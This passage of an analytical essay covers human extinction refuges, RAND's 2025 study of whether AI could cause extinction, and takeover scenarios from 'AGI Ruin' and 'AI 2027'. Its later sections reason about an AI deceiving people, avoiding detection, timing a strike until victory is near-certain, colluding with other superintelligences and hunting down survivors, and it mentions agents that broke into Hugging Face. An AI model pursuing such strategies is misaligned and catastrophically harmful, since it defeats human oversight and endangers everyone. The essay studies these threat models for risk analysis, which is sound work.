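None of these shelters was designed to preserve the species. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, a draft of a book chapter that came out the following year, asked whether one should be. His argument starts from the sizes of past disasters. For wars, earthquakes and several other kinds, the yearly chance of an event with a severity *S* greater than *s* roughly follows a power law:

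P(S > s) = k · s^(−α)

Here *k* is a constant, and a smaller α means very large events are more common relative to small ones. Hanson uses an α of 0.41 for deaths in war. When α is below one, most of the expected deaths come from the few largest events.

The power law cannot continue unchanged once an event is large enough to kill everybody, so Hanson considers two ways it might end. If all people are about equally vulnerable, deaths rise with severity until nobody is left. In that case, an event that kills 99% of humanity and spares the rest is very unlikely, and his figures give about a one in a thousand chance of extinction each year.

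If people differ a great deal in how well they can resist, the last survivors are much harder to kill than the first victims. Hanson represents this with

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

where *D* is the number of deaths and *T* the total population. The number of survivors works out as T²/(S + T). A disaster with a severity equal to the whole population kills half of it, and one 99 times as severe still leaves 1%. To get below 100 survivors out of 8.2 billion, the severity has to be about 82 million times the population. On this version the chance of ending up with fewer than 100 people is only one in 500,000 a year.

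The two versions differ by a factor of 500, and the data can't show which is right, because no recorded disaster has come close to killing everyone. Hanson calls the analysis very crude. It also treats disasters as random events, whereas an attacker trying to kill everyone would concentrate on the people hardest to kill. Still, the crews, islanders and forest peoples described so far differ greatly in what they could withstand, which favours the second version for most dangers.

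Hanson assumes that humanity would die out if fewer than 100 people remained close together. He suggests that a refuge could lower this threshold by storing sperm or other genetic material. By his formula, halving the threshold cuts the rate of fatal disasters by about a quarter. He says that cutting it from 1,000 to 10 would be as good as a fiftyfold reduction in disasters, but the same formula gives only about sevenfold.

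His refuge would hold about 100 people in well-stocked, secret rooms deep in a mine, with some way to monitor the surface. He would fill it with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, because 100 people cannot run an industrial society. Their machines would soon break, and most books would describe things they could not make. He suggests that occupants take turns, returning between stays to a protected region where they live simply and practise their skills. He also proposes trials in which people leave a refuge and try to support themselves nearby, but nobody has held one.

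### The cost argument

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, argues that preventing extinction may be worth a great deal even when its probability is very low, because the benefit includes every human life that would follow. He worked through the argument for asteroid impacts, but it applies to refuges in the same way. A refuge for 100 people may therefore be a good use of money, even though it looks like a poor one if one counts only those 100.

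Suppose a refuge costs two billion dollars and lowers the chance of extinction this century by one in a million. If we count only the 8.2 billion people now alive, it saves 8,200 lives on average, at about 240,000 dollars each. The best health programmes in poor countries save a life for a few thousand dollars. But if ten trillion people would live in the future if humanity survived, the same refuge saves ten million lives on average, at 200 dollars each.

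Not everyone accepts that people who may never exist should count in this way. Even for those who do, the result depends entirely on the one-in-a-million figure, which is invented here and nobody knows how to measure. If the true figure were one in a billion, the price would rise to 200,000 dollars a life. Matheny also wrote that he knew of no self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied refuge designed to protect humanity from a range of dangers, and none has opened since.

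### Keeping people inside all the time

*Existential Risks* (Jebari, 2014) proposes an underground refuge whose main feature is permanent occupation. Karim Jebari, a Swedish philosopher, took the idea from safety engineering. Engineers expect complex systems to fail in unforeseen ways, so they add barriers that work whatever the cause and try to make each one independent of the others. The refuge would be such a barrier against what he calls "black swan" extinction events, meaning those nobody has thought of.

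Each site would hold about 150 people aged 18 to 40. The figure of 150 is Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many stable relationships one person can maintain. He would not add extra women to speed up repopulation, because an uneven sex ratio tends to cause conflict, but he would store frozen embryos for genetic variety. Most occupants would be drafted at random, as for jury service, and would serve for about a year alongside a small permanent staff of engineers, doctors, psychologists and gardeners.

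The main advantage of keeping a refuge continuously occupied is that people would already be inside when a catastrophe began. But each year's replacements could bring in an infection. Jebari would quarantine them for at least a few weeks, which may not be enough, since cold viruses persisted for months among isolated Antarctic crews. Overlapping crews or longer quarantines might reduce the risk, but people would have to spend longer underground.

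Jebari also worries that occupants would open the door too early, perhaps to look for their families. He suggests letting them out only if a majority agrees, or using a temporary automatic lock triggered by a signal of global disaster, such as a dramatic fall in share prices. Share prices seem a bad choice of signal, because in 2020 world markets crashed in late February and March, when COVID-19 had already reached dozens of countries. Jebari admits that too little is known about how people would behave, and wants the first crews to provide the evidence.

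The site would have provisions for at least a few decades, with crops under lamps, fish tanks and a small nuclear reactor. Jebari bases his cost estimate on an American Ohio-class submarine, which has a reactor and a crew of similar size and costs two billion dollars. Even at ten times that price, he argues, a refuge would cost far less than a Moon colony, which he puts at roughly 700 billion dollars for 80 people plus 150 billion a year.

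The comparison with the Moon is fair, but new American missile submarines cost several times Jebari's two billion dollars. A refuge also needs decades of supplies and much more living space, so his upper figure of 20 billion dollars a site is probably the safer estimate.

Jebari thinks that rich and middle-income countries could each afford one such refuge. If forty did, 6,000 people would be underground at any time. An attacker with a 90% chance of reaching each site would reach all forty only about 1.5% of the time, if the sites failed independently. Forty copies of one design, with the same reactor and suppliers, would not fail independently. Jebari's own principle is that barriers should be as different from one another as possible, but following it would raise the cost of each refuge.

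### Independence from the surface

Living underground for decades raises problems of food and heat that a shorter stay avoids. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, list ten qualities of a good refuge. It should be isolated, secret, self-sufficient and continuously occupied, and others should be able to reach it. People should want to live there and find it pleasant. The refuge also needs a way to monitor the outside world, enough people to repopulate it, and seeds, tools and libraries for rebuilding.

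Some of these qualities conflict. A refuge that outsiders can easily reach is harder to keep secret and isolated, and a large founding population needs more food. Civil-defence shelters are easy to reach and have almost none of the other qualities. A missile submarine is secret and isolated, but its crew can live aboard for only a few months.

Baum and his co-authors treat surface independence as the "gold standard" for refuges. A surface-independent refuge can be underground, under water or in space, and it protects its occupants both from the catastrophe and from dangerous survivors outside. A shelter that filters outside air is not surface-independent, because it still needs that air.

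A refuge can stockpile food, grow it or synthesize it chemically. At 0.7 kilograms of dry food a day each, 150 people would need about 1,150 tonnes for 30 years, and much of it would lose its vitamins long before the 30 years were up. Crops also freshen the air, but growing them under lamps takes a lot of power. A person's food supplies an average of about 120 watts. If lamps and crops together turn 1% of the electricity into food energy, each person needs 12 kilowatts, and 150 people need 1.8 megawatts. Baum and colleagues point out that making food chemically takes less energy, though the food may be less pleasant to eat.

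Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, and a reactor also gives off about twice that much heat while generating it. Deep rock carries heat away slowly, so without cooling the refuge would become too hot to live in. Baum and colleagues suggest networks of pipes through the surrounding rock, sites beside running groundwater, or refuges built in ice. Each of these options limits where a refuge can go.

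Refuges in space would be the most isolated but very expensive. Baum and colleagues propose reducing the cost by adding refuges to missions that governments and companies already plan to fly for science, prestige or profit. Today's space stations depend too much on Earth to serve as refuges. Nobody has built a surface-independent refuge of any kind.

### Beckstead's reply

Beckstead's paper came out in the same issue of the journal *Futures* as the work of Baum and colleagues, and reaches a much less hopeful conclusion. He describes building a refuge as a bet on three things:

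- a global catastrophe will happen;
- the people in the refuge will survive it;
- they will then have advantages that let them help civilisation recover when the people outside could not do so alone.

If any of these fails, he sees no distinctive reason to build the refuge. He sorts the proposed catastrophes by whether the last two conditions could hold.

| Class | Examples | Why a refuge would add little |
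|---|---|---|
| Overkill | runaway AI, alien invasion, self-copying nanomachines, some physics disasters | the people inside would die too |
| Underkill | earthquakes, hurricanes | enough people and resources would be left outside |
| Very long environmental damage | climate change, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts | the damage would outlast any stay |
| Sole survivors of intense destruction | possibly an engineered pandemic or a cobalt bomb | some people outside would probably survive too |
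| Global food crisis | huge eruptions, asteroid impacts, nuclear winter | its stores would be a tiny part of the world's food |
| Social collapse | the aftermath of a great war or pandemic | it would hold few of the survivors and few of their skills |

The underkill class is a direct response to Hanson, whose power law allows for earthquakes of any size. Rock breaks before it can store the energy for an earthquake much above magnitude 9.6. Chile had one of about that size in 1960, and it was nowhere near a global catastrophe. Hurricanes probably also have a physical limit.

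Beckstead finds hardly any catastrophe that would leave a refuge's occupants as the only survivors, the case in which advocates had placed much of their hope. He cites a 1979 study for the US Congress which estimated that an all-out nuclear war would kill 35–77% of Americans and 20–40% of the Soviet population within 30 days. A cobalt bomb, a weapon meant to leave lasting radioactivity, might do more, but there is no public evidence that anyone has built one, and two analyses cast doubt on whether its fallout could reach everywhere. An engineered pandemic would have to infect the most isolated peoples on Earth, which Beckstead thinks would be extremely hard.

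He sees more value in refuges after a food crisis or a social collapse. A secret, well-stocked site might keep its food while people elsewhere fought over theirs or shared it too thinly for anyone to survive. Its occupants might also be the only survivors with food, tools, skills and good organisation in one place. But an armed group that seized grain stores, or a community of survivalists, could do much the same. He concludes that money would probably do more good spent on preventing pandemics and nuclear war, on the world's general stock of food and skills, or on ways to expand food production quickly.

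Jebari's argument does not depend on any item in the table, because his refuges are for dangers that nobody has foreseen. Beckstead answers that unforeseen dangers will probably follow the pattern of the known ones and kill too many people or too few for a refuge to matter, though he concedes that he cannot prove it. The known dangers are only the ones people happened to think of, so their pattern is weak evidence about the rest. But a disaster does have to fall within a narrow range to kill everyone outside a refuge and nobody inside.

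Beckstead's view of runaway AI as overkill fits an AI that keeps hunting people after the first strike. But people already in a sealed refuge might well survive if the AI used a weapon whose effects fade and then stopped attacking. Beckstead classifies catastrophes by cause, and AI could cause several very different kinds.

Beckstead's other objections concern whether a refuge is worth its cost, and it is worth less if islanders and forest peoples would survive anyway. For an attacker who must reach everyone, however, each of those groups is another obstacle. Only his second condition has to hold for a strike to miss someone, and one occupied refuge anywhere would be enough.

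### Sealed rooms against disease

Since about 2022, a few small groups with charitable funding have worked on much cheaper refuges meant to protect only against airborne disease. The basic design is an inflatable plastic room inside a garage, barn or warehouse. Fans push outside air through several filters in a row and keep the pressure slightly higher inside than out, so any leak blows outwards. Hospitals and electronics factories have long used the same principles.

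By one rough estimate, the materials for a six-person shelter would cost about 46,400 dollars, or 7,700 dollars each, including food, a power supply and a protective suit but not labour. Jebari's refuge would cost at least 13 million dollars a person, about 1,700 times as much. The shelter is cheaper because it provides almost nothing except clean air. It offers no protection from blast or attackers, and its occupants rely on outside air and steady electricity.

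Most of the evidence for the design comes from tests of its parts. Tests at Los Alamos during the Cold War showed that filters in series can remove almost every particle, but there is no published test in which people lived in a complete shelter for a year. Its supporters see it as a way to gain time, not as a permanent home. If the disease stayed in the soil and water, the occupants would still need a treatment or a safer place to go.

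In RAND's *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) asked whether equipment alone could protect the United States until drugs or vaccines were ready. They considered three kinds of disease and proposed a different main defence for each.

| Type of disease | Main defence | What Patel and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads quickly between people | reusable masks and cleaner indoor air | stockpile enough for all vital workers and workplaces |
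| Spreads widely before people feel ill | early detection by genetic sequencing | test waste water linked to ten large international airports, and nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers, every day |
| Multiplies and persists in the environment | "safe zones" with filtered air, and full protective suits | build prototypes and test them |

Patel and colleagues conclude that physical defences are plausible in all three cases, and that individual governments, and possibly philanthropists, could afford useful investments. To reach this conclusion, they assumed a disease close to the worst case and a public response close to the best, with officials acting quickly and the public widely complying. The response to COVID-19 fell far short of that in most countries. Patel and colleagues describe their work as neither precise nor conclusive.

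Their advice on shelters shows that the work is still at an early stage. They could recommend stockpiling masks because factories already make them. For safe zones, they present two designs, one highly engineered and one simpler for an ordinary house, and ask for prototypes and answers to basic questions about how well such protection works. They were also trying to keep a country's essential services running, which takes millions of people, whereas an attacker aiming at complete coverage could fail by missing a single household.

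These boxed plastic shelters depend on warning as much as the Swiss cellars do, because people have to know that they need them. The detection system that Patel and colleagues propose could give some warning, perhaps weeks, if a disease took that long to spread. It would give no warning of an attack that used something other than disease, or of one that was over in a day.

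## RAND's study of whether AI could kill everyone

Shelters, islands and forests each protect people from some dangers but not others, so the number of survivors depends on the method of attack. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published in May 2025, examines whether each of three methods could kill everyone. RAND (2024) had already assessed AI for the US Department of Homeland Security, alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes and other hazards. The 2025 study dealt only with extinction.

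### A hypothesis to refute

The three researchers, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, too numerous and too scattered for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American, they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A catastrophe that destroyed civilisation but left survivors did not count as extinction.

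Like complete coverage, this standard allows no survivors, but it lets the deaths take years. Any obstacle that would stop an attacker with years to work would also stop one relying on a single strike. But a slower attack might succeed where a single strike would fail, because it could kill people the strike would miss.

Vermeer and his colleagues chose this approach because they doubted the value of forecasts, which often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%. In September 2026, the Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* quoted him calling such forecasts "prophecies" because they all rest on untestable assumptions about how people would die. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* similarly argues that these numbers do not come from any validated model.

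People who expect extinction often give few details of it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects in the same article that it must be possible to disprove a scientific claim. RAND's hypothesis meets that test, since one good scenario would refute it.

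However, the word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a scenario that might well kill everyone would not be enough. The hypothesis could hold even if the danger were large. The findings on each method are more informative than the overall verdict, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) quotes them from the report.

| Method | Finding | Effect of people being scattered |
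|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | no plausible way to cause extinction | many would be far from any explosion |
| Disease | unclear whether extinction is likely, but not ruled out | isolated communities would have to be reached separately |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | a true extinction threat | none, once nowhere is habitable |

### Nuclear war

Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads. Vermeer and his colleagues expected survivors even if an AI could launch all of them. Spread evenly over all the land outside Antarctica, there would be one warhead for every 11,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Jamaica. Vermeer adds that there are too few to contaminate all the world's usable farmland with radiation.

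Smoke is a greater danger to people far from the explosions. Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, where rain would not wash it out and it would block sunlight for years. Temperatures, rainfall and harvests would fall. Scientists first warned of this "nuclear winter" in the 1980s. Vermeer responds that even the worst choice of targets would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs.

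Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, uses the same asteroid as a warning. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice for a lecture he was to give at Stanford University in October, describes the impact's effects as physically similar to a nuclear war's but more extreme. About 75% of known species died out. Toon and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the impact's fires left about 15 billion tonnes of soot, while the usual worst case for a war between the United States and Russia is 150 million tonnes, a hundredth as much. The comparison only partly supports Vermeer, because a far milder disaster could still kill every human.

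Famine studies test human survival more directly. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than five billion people could die after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and more than two billion after one between India and Pakistan. Even the larger toll would leave about a billion people alive, given the world population they used. In their worst case, Australia could still feed its people, which is consistent with Boyd and Wilson's ranking of island refuges.

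A smaller war would also affect the whole planet. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* (Piacente, 2026) describes a University of Exeter simulation in which a limited war on the Ukraine-Russia border puts five million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The northern hemisphere cools by about 1°C on average in the first year and Russia by up to 5°C, and the disruption lasts about six years. Around 40% of the long-lived radioactive material falls in the southern hemisphere, where Australia and New Zealand are. That would be a lasting health problem there, but it is weak evidence of a threat to everyone's life. Past atmospheric nuclear tests, with a combined yield of more than 400 megatons, spread fallout over both hemispheres but gave most people only a small extra dose of radiation.

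All these estimates depend on a long chain of calculations. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* explains that researchers must first estimate how much soot the explosions and fires would lift, then how that soot would affect the climate. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found the greatest uncertainty at the two ends of the chain, in the fires and in how people would respond. Errors also compound from step to step. If each of six steps had an independent error of about a factor of two, the final estimate would typically be off by a factor of five or six, or by a factor of 64 if all the errors went in the same direction.

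Some researchers expect much less soot. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated in 2018 that little of the soot from a regional war would rise high enough to stay in the air for years. By contrast, according to Toon's lecture notice, deaths from environmental damage and social breakdown could approach the world's population. The National Academies did not assess fallout, so their study cannot confirm Vermeer's point about farmland. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee wanted future work to focus less on extreme cases. That is sensible for most planning, but assessing the risk of extinction requires studying the extreme cases.

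The models also barely cover what happens when institutions fail. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could raise food prices sharply and bring down water and power systems far from any explosion. Those failures would hurt subsistence farmers and forest peoples least.

RAND judges that "a single nuclear winter" is unlikely to cause extinction, and this is probably right for one war fought with today's weapons. Even the high estimates of famine deaths fall well short of the whole population, and the dispute about soot is mostly over whether those estimates are too high. The report does not claim that the survivors would be safe from whatever came next.

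### Disease and the people who shut the door

Vermeer and his colleagues were less reassuring about disease. They judged that an engineered disease could kill nearly everyone it infected and spread worldwide. They could not determine whether extinction was likely, because the attacker would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Vermeer writes that communities would "inevitably" isolate themselves in a pandemic that threatened the species.

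People might well try to keep a disease out, but most countries that tried to keep out influenza in 1918 failed, and the few places that succeeded had warning. A disease that spread widely before anyone noticed it would give much less warning.

Vermeer's argument is stronger for people who would be isolated anyway, such as people wintering in Antarctica, submarine crews on patrol and peoples who refuse contact, because they would not have to learn of a pandemic before isolating themselves. A disease that persisted in the environment could still infect submarine crews when they returned for supplies.

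Whether a strike causes extinction also depends on how many people survive it. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. On her estimate, an attacker could miss several thousand people and still probably cause extinction eventually.

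### Heating the planet

Vermeer does not think that ordinary climate change could cause extinction, because people would move to places that were still habitable, even as far as the poles. But deliberate heating with enough of certain industrial gases would make the Earth's whole surface uninhabitable. These gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

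Being scattered would not protect people from a hot enough climate, because islands, forests and polar stations all share one atmosphere. Deep water would keep a submarine cool, but its crew would still need food from the surface. Only a refuge that needed nothing from the surface could last.

The hypothesis survived only because Vermeer and his colleagues found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in the heating. They had found a method that could kill everyone but could not show that AI would be essential to it. That distinction is reasonable for a study of AI, but it offers little comfort about the gases, which people could also misuse.

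Heating would be gradual because the gases would have to accumulate and the oceans would take decades to warm fully. Like Greenblatt's estimates for AI takeover, the finding suggests that scattered people are safer from an attacker who must reach each of them than from the slow loss of every place to live.

### Four requirements

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon conclude that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

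- the objective of causing it;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

Vermeer says an AI lacking any one of these would fail. He also thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, and notes that developers have already observed some capacity for scheming and deception in AI.

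A list like this doesn't prove that the danger is tiny, because a system able to run factories without people would probably also be good at persuading them. If each of the four requirements had a one in five chance of being met, and they were independent, the chance of meeting all of them would be one in 625. If the three abilities always came together, the chance would be one in 25. These figures are only an illustration, and the study gives no probabilities of its own.

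The Los Angeles Times column goes further than the study. It says that Vermeer and his colleagues thought extinction "probably should be" ruled out, but the study did not rule out extinction by disease and called heating a true threat. The column also stresses that all three methods need human action. That is a weaker obstacle than the column implies, because the abilities the study lists include persuading or deceiving people.

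The same column discusses the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and attributes it to OpenAI's decision to switch off safeguards during a test. The incident is much better evidence about how people supervise AI systems than about whether an AI could run weapons or factories, since the agents were breaking into computers.

### Why the first blow would not be enough

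Vermeer includes the fourth requirement because he expects the first attack to leave survivors. He argues that even if society collapsed, extinction would require further action, and the AI would have to keep working after the people who supported it had died. Both the nuclear and the disease scenarios therefore need a follow-up phase.

Repeating the same attack would probably not work as well the second time, because the survivors of the first would not be a random sample of humanity. Some would have lived because the disease could not kill them and others because it never reached them, so both groups would be harder to kill the same way. Two attacks in a row that each killed 99.99% of the people then alive would leave only about 80, but to achieve that, the attacker would have to find the isolated groups or use a different method.

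Heating may be an exception to the report's general requirement that an AI be able to operate without human maintainers. The Sociable lists three minimum abilities for heating, and this is not one of them. The difference makes sense if the gases keep warming the planet for centuries after their release, because an AI that had already released enough gas might then be able to cause extinction without outliving its maintainers for long.

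### Time to respond

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon expect extinction threats of this kind to develop slowly enough for people to respond. This is another reason to doubt that a single strike could kill everyone, and it is most convincing when people can see what is happening. Famine after a nuclear war would take months or years, giving some countries time to ration food and change their crops. A pandemic would leave less time, and perhaps none in places it had already reached.

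Heating is the slowest of the three threats, but people could not wait for long-lived gases to clear once they were in the air, so a useful response would have to come early. An AI that was good at avoiding detection would shorten the time available, and the study treats that ability as a condition of success. The authors' expectation therefore depends on people noticing in time.

Vermeer recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful warming gases, improving pandemic detection and investing in AI safety research. These measures would reduce the danger whoever caused it. He rejects stopping AI development because people highly value its likely benefits. Whether people should give up those benefits is a judgement that an analysis of how hard extinction would be cannot settle.

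### Three methods and human planners

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on extinction risk, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The group argues that the study gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to nuclear war, disease and global heating. It also objects that the study's three researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves. It adds that taking control would require far fewer deaths than extinction, though that is a separate question from whether a strike could kill everyone.

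A reader defended RAND's limited scope, saying that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools and that the critics should offer a counterexample. The request is fair, since otherwise no evidence could count against the critics' claim. But if the critics failed to name a fourth method, that would prove little. People who knew nothing of nuclear physics could not have listed nuclear weapons as a danger, and *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* chose its three methods because people already saw them as threats. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, also stresses the subject's deep uncertainty.

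The report also acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine several methods. Testing each method alone can make survivors look safer than they would be, because a place that protects people from one danger may protect them poorly from another. Luke Kemp, an existential risk researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, makes a similar point about countries in the Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026). His group ranked Australia as the best placed to survive a global disaster, but he says there is "no place to hide".

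The no-survivors standard could also exclude attacks that eventually lead to extinction. The report warns that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so humanity could die out even if enough people survived at first.

### Findings that survive the criticism

The objection that people cannot foresee what a superior planner could do applies mainly to the reassuring findings. It does not undo the finding on heating, because one workable method is enough to show that extinction is physically possible. An AI that thought of better methods would only increase the danger.

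Part of the nuclear finding also holds for a cleverer planner, which would face the same land area and the same 12,000 or so warheads unless it built more. The difficulty of reaching isolated people in the disease scenario is less fixed, since an AI might find ways to reach them that RAND did not consider. RAND concluded only that it could not rule out extinction by disease.

The study also gives good reason to think that extinction by these three methods would have to be deliberate. An accidental war or a pandemic that escaped from a laboratory could kill an enormous number of people, but nobody would be pursuing the survivors.

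The four requirements give researchers something more definite to examine than a forecast. They can test whether AI systems deceive people and check how much work in power stations, chip factories and data centres still depends on humans. An AI's objectives are much harder to check, and the study offers no way to do so.

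## Scenarios in which survivors are hunted down after the strike

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the first attack leaves people alive, and drones kill them afterwards. RAND's researchers also expected any first attack to leave survivors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect no survivors. They think a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at almost everything, would strike only when it was sure to win, perhaps by a method nobody has foreseen.

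### Waiting until victory is certain

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that destroying humanity becomes a real option for an AI only when it fully expects to defeat its creators. Until then it does better to wait, because it is still growing more capable. It would act once another month seemed unlikely to change its plan. Yudkowsky uses this argument to explain why tests on weaker systems might not reveal the danger. Waiting would also affect a strike's coverage, because the AI could use the time to close gaps in its plan.

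How long an AI can wait before striking depends on what might go wrong in the meantime. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing if it strikes today, and each month of growth halves that chance. After ten months the chance of losing is about one in 10,000. But suppose each month also brings a 1% risk that people discover the plan or build a rival. Waiting then helps for only three months, after which each further month adds more risk than it removes. If the AI strikes at that point, its chance of losing is a little over 1%. An AI under pressure would probably strike earlier, and miss more people, than one with no competitor.

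Yudkowsky also thinks people cannot predict the method, because a more capable AI would consider options that never occur to them. He imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They would not understand why the air came out cold, because the machine uses facts about nature they did not know. His own example of a lethal method relies on nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the molecular scale. He offers it as a lower bound because he expects a superintelligence to do at least as well as a plan he can devise.

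He concedes that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at tic-tac-toe, because the game is so simple. Surprise matters most in subjects people understand poorly, such as the human mind, which is his example, and perhaps human biology. But reaching every person also depends on distance, energy and time, which physics describes well. The possibility of unknown methods is therefore a weaker reason to expect a strike to reach everyone than to expect humanity to be defeated.

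According to the publisher's description of *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), superintelligences would defeat humanity as easily as modern chess programs beat the best human players. The sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", considers whether a superintelligence would need a long time to gain a decisive technological advantage, according to the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*.

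The chess comparison works well for the outcome, since anyone can predict that a chess program will beat them without predicting any of its moves. But the program wins by trapping one king, usually while the loser still has several other pieces on the board. So chess is better evidence that humanity would lose a war than that nobody would be left alive. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book goes further, and lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among three questions the book does not settle.

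### The race ending

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with the blogger Scott Alexander and three others. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and splits into two endings in October 2027, after staff find signs that its best AI, Agent-4, is working against them. In one ending the company slows down. In the "race" ending a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor only two months behind.

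Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it gathers power through advice and lobbying. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing. Both countries set up AI-run industrial zones, which are making a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two sides' AIs propose a peace in which they are both replaced by Consensus-1, a joint successor that inherits their aims and has no rival.

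The AI waits unusually long before attacking, because each gain in power makes success more certain. By mid-2030 its factories have filled their zones and large parts of the ocean, and the remaining people are in the way. It attacks them with biological weapons. "Most are dead within hours", and drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

The writers call the scenario their best guess at one of many possible futures, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say that forecasting the strategy of an AI more capable than themselves is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and that they are not particularly attached to this version of events.

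Because drones hunt down survivors later, the first attack in this scenario is easier than a strike that must reach everyone. It has to stop only the people who could respond before the drones arrive, such as governments, armed forces and the engineers who could cut the power to data centres. A polar crew or a forest people could be left for months. Missile submarine crews could not safely be left that long, and the scenario may rely on new interceptors to stop their long-range missiles, which the arms race has produced by 2029.

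Adding independent refuges protects people very well against a single strike, but it delays their deaths only briefly if the attacker then searches patiently for survivors. Suppose the first attack leaves 100 separate groups alive, and each month the search has a 20% chance of finding each group that remains. After about 34 months there is a 95% chance that nobody is left. With 1,000 groups, reaching that point takes only about ten months longer.

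Being hard to find helps survivors much more. If the search has a 2% chance of finding each group in a given month, clearing all 100 groups takes about 31 years. If even one group cannot be found, the search never finishes.

Submarine crews and families in cellars would soon have to come out for food, even if no one had found them. Forest peoples and farming islanders would remain isolated unless the search reached them.

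### What the hunt takes for granted

Beckstead's view of runaway AI as "overkill" takes for granted several things that a follow-up phase would need.

Hunting down survivors requires machines that keep running without people. AI Impacts argued that people would notice an AI testing its own supply chain. In AI 2027's race ending, people notice and approve, because the new economy brings cures for most diseases and a generous income for everyone. By the time Consensus-1 attacks, its robot economy has also been growing for about two years. This is a plausible answer to AI Impacts, though it depends on nearly everyone staying content while machines take over the world's industry.

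An AI without such an economy might try to persuade or force people with the right skills to keep working. AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small group the AI chose, because it would need the cooperation of all the relevant experts, who live all over the world. The AI would also have to spare these experts, so it could not kill everyone while it still needed them.

AI Impacts also considers an AI with no long-term goals, which might kill everyone it could reach and perish itself, as in a murder-suicide. Such an attacker would probably not search for survivors for long, so people in a well-stocked refuge might outlast it.

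The machines also need fuel, spare parts and some way to find people. If the factories made a steady million robots a month from the end of 2028, they would have made about 18 million by mid-2030, or one for every 28 square kilometres of the Earth's surface, oceans included. Output rises in the scenario, so its total would be higher, but only some of the robots would be available to search. That many robots would make it hard for people on an open island to escape notice. They would help less in finding a boat in deep water or people in a sealed mine, and *AI 2027*, which describes the hunt in half a sentence, doesn't explain how the drones would find either.

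The hunt also depends on the attacker having no rival. A second powerful AI could shelter survivors or keep the drones busy elsewhere. Yudkowsky thinks rivals would be little help. In *AGI Ruin*, he expects 20 superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because each could examine the others' code well enough to rely on their promises, perhaps to share the universe, while people could not. Nobody has tested this claim on systems of that ability, and much of the later debate depends on it.

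Finally, the attacker needs a reason to hunt survivors. The reason in *AI 2027* is weak, since people in a bunker or under the sea would hardly obstruct a factory. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* responds to forecasters who think it would be incredibly difficult to kill nearly everyone. It accepts that an AI might ignore people in remote places as long as they posed no threat and did not start rebuilding civilisation, but says they would still suffer the side effects of the AI's expanding industry.

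That expansion can be fast. *AI 2027* estimates that a fully autonomous robot economy would at first double in about a year. If that rate held, an industry covering a thousandth of the Earth's land would cover all of it in ten years, though shortages of materials or energy might slow it a great deal. Either way, the expansion would endanger survivors even if nothing searched for them.

### Buterin's objection

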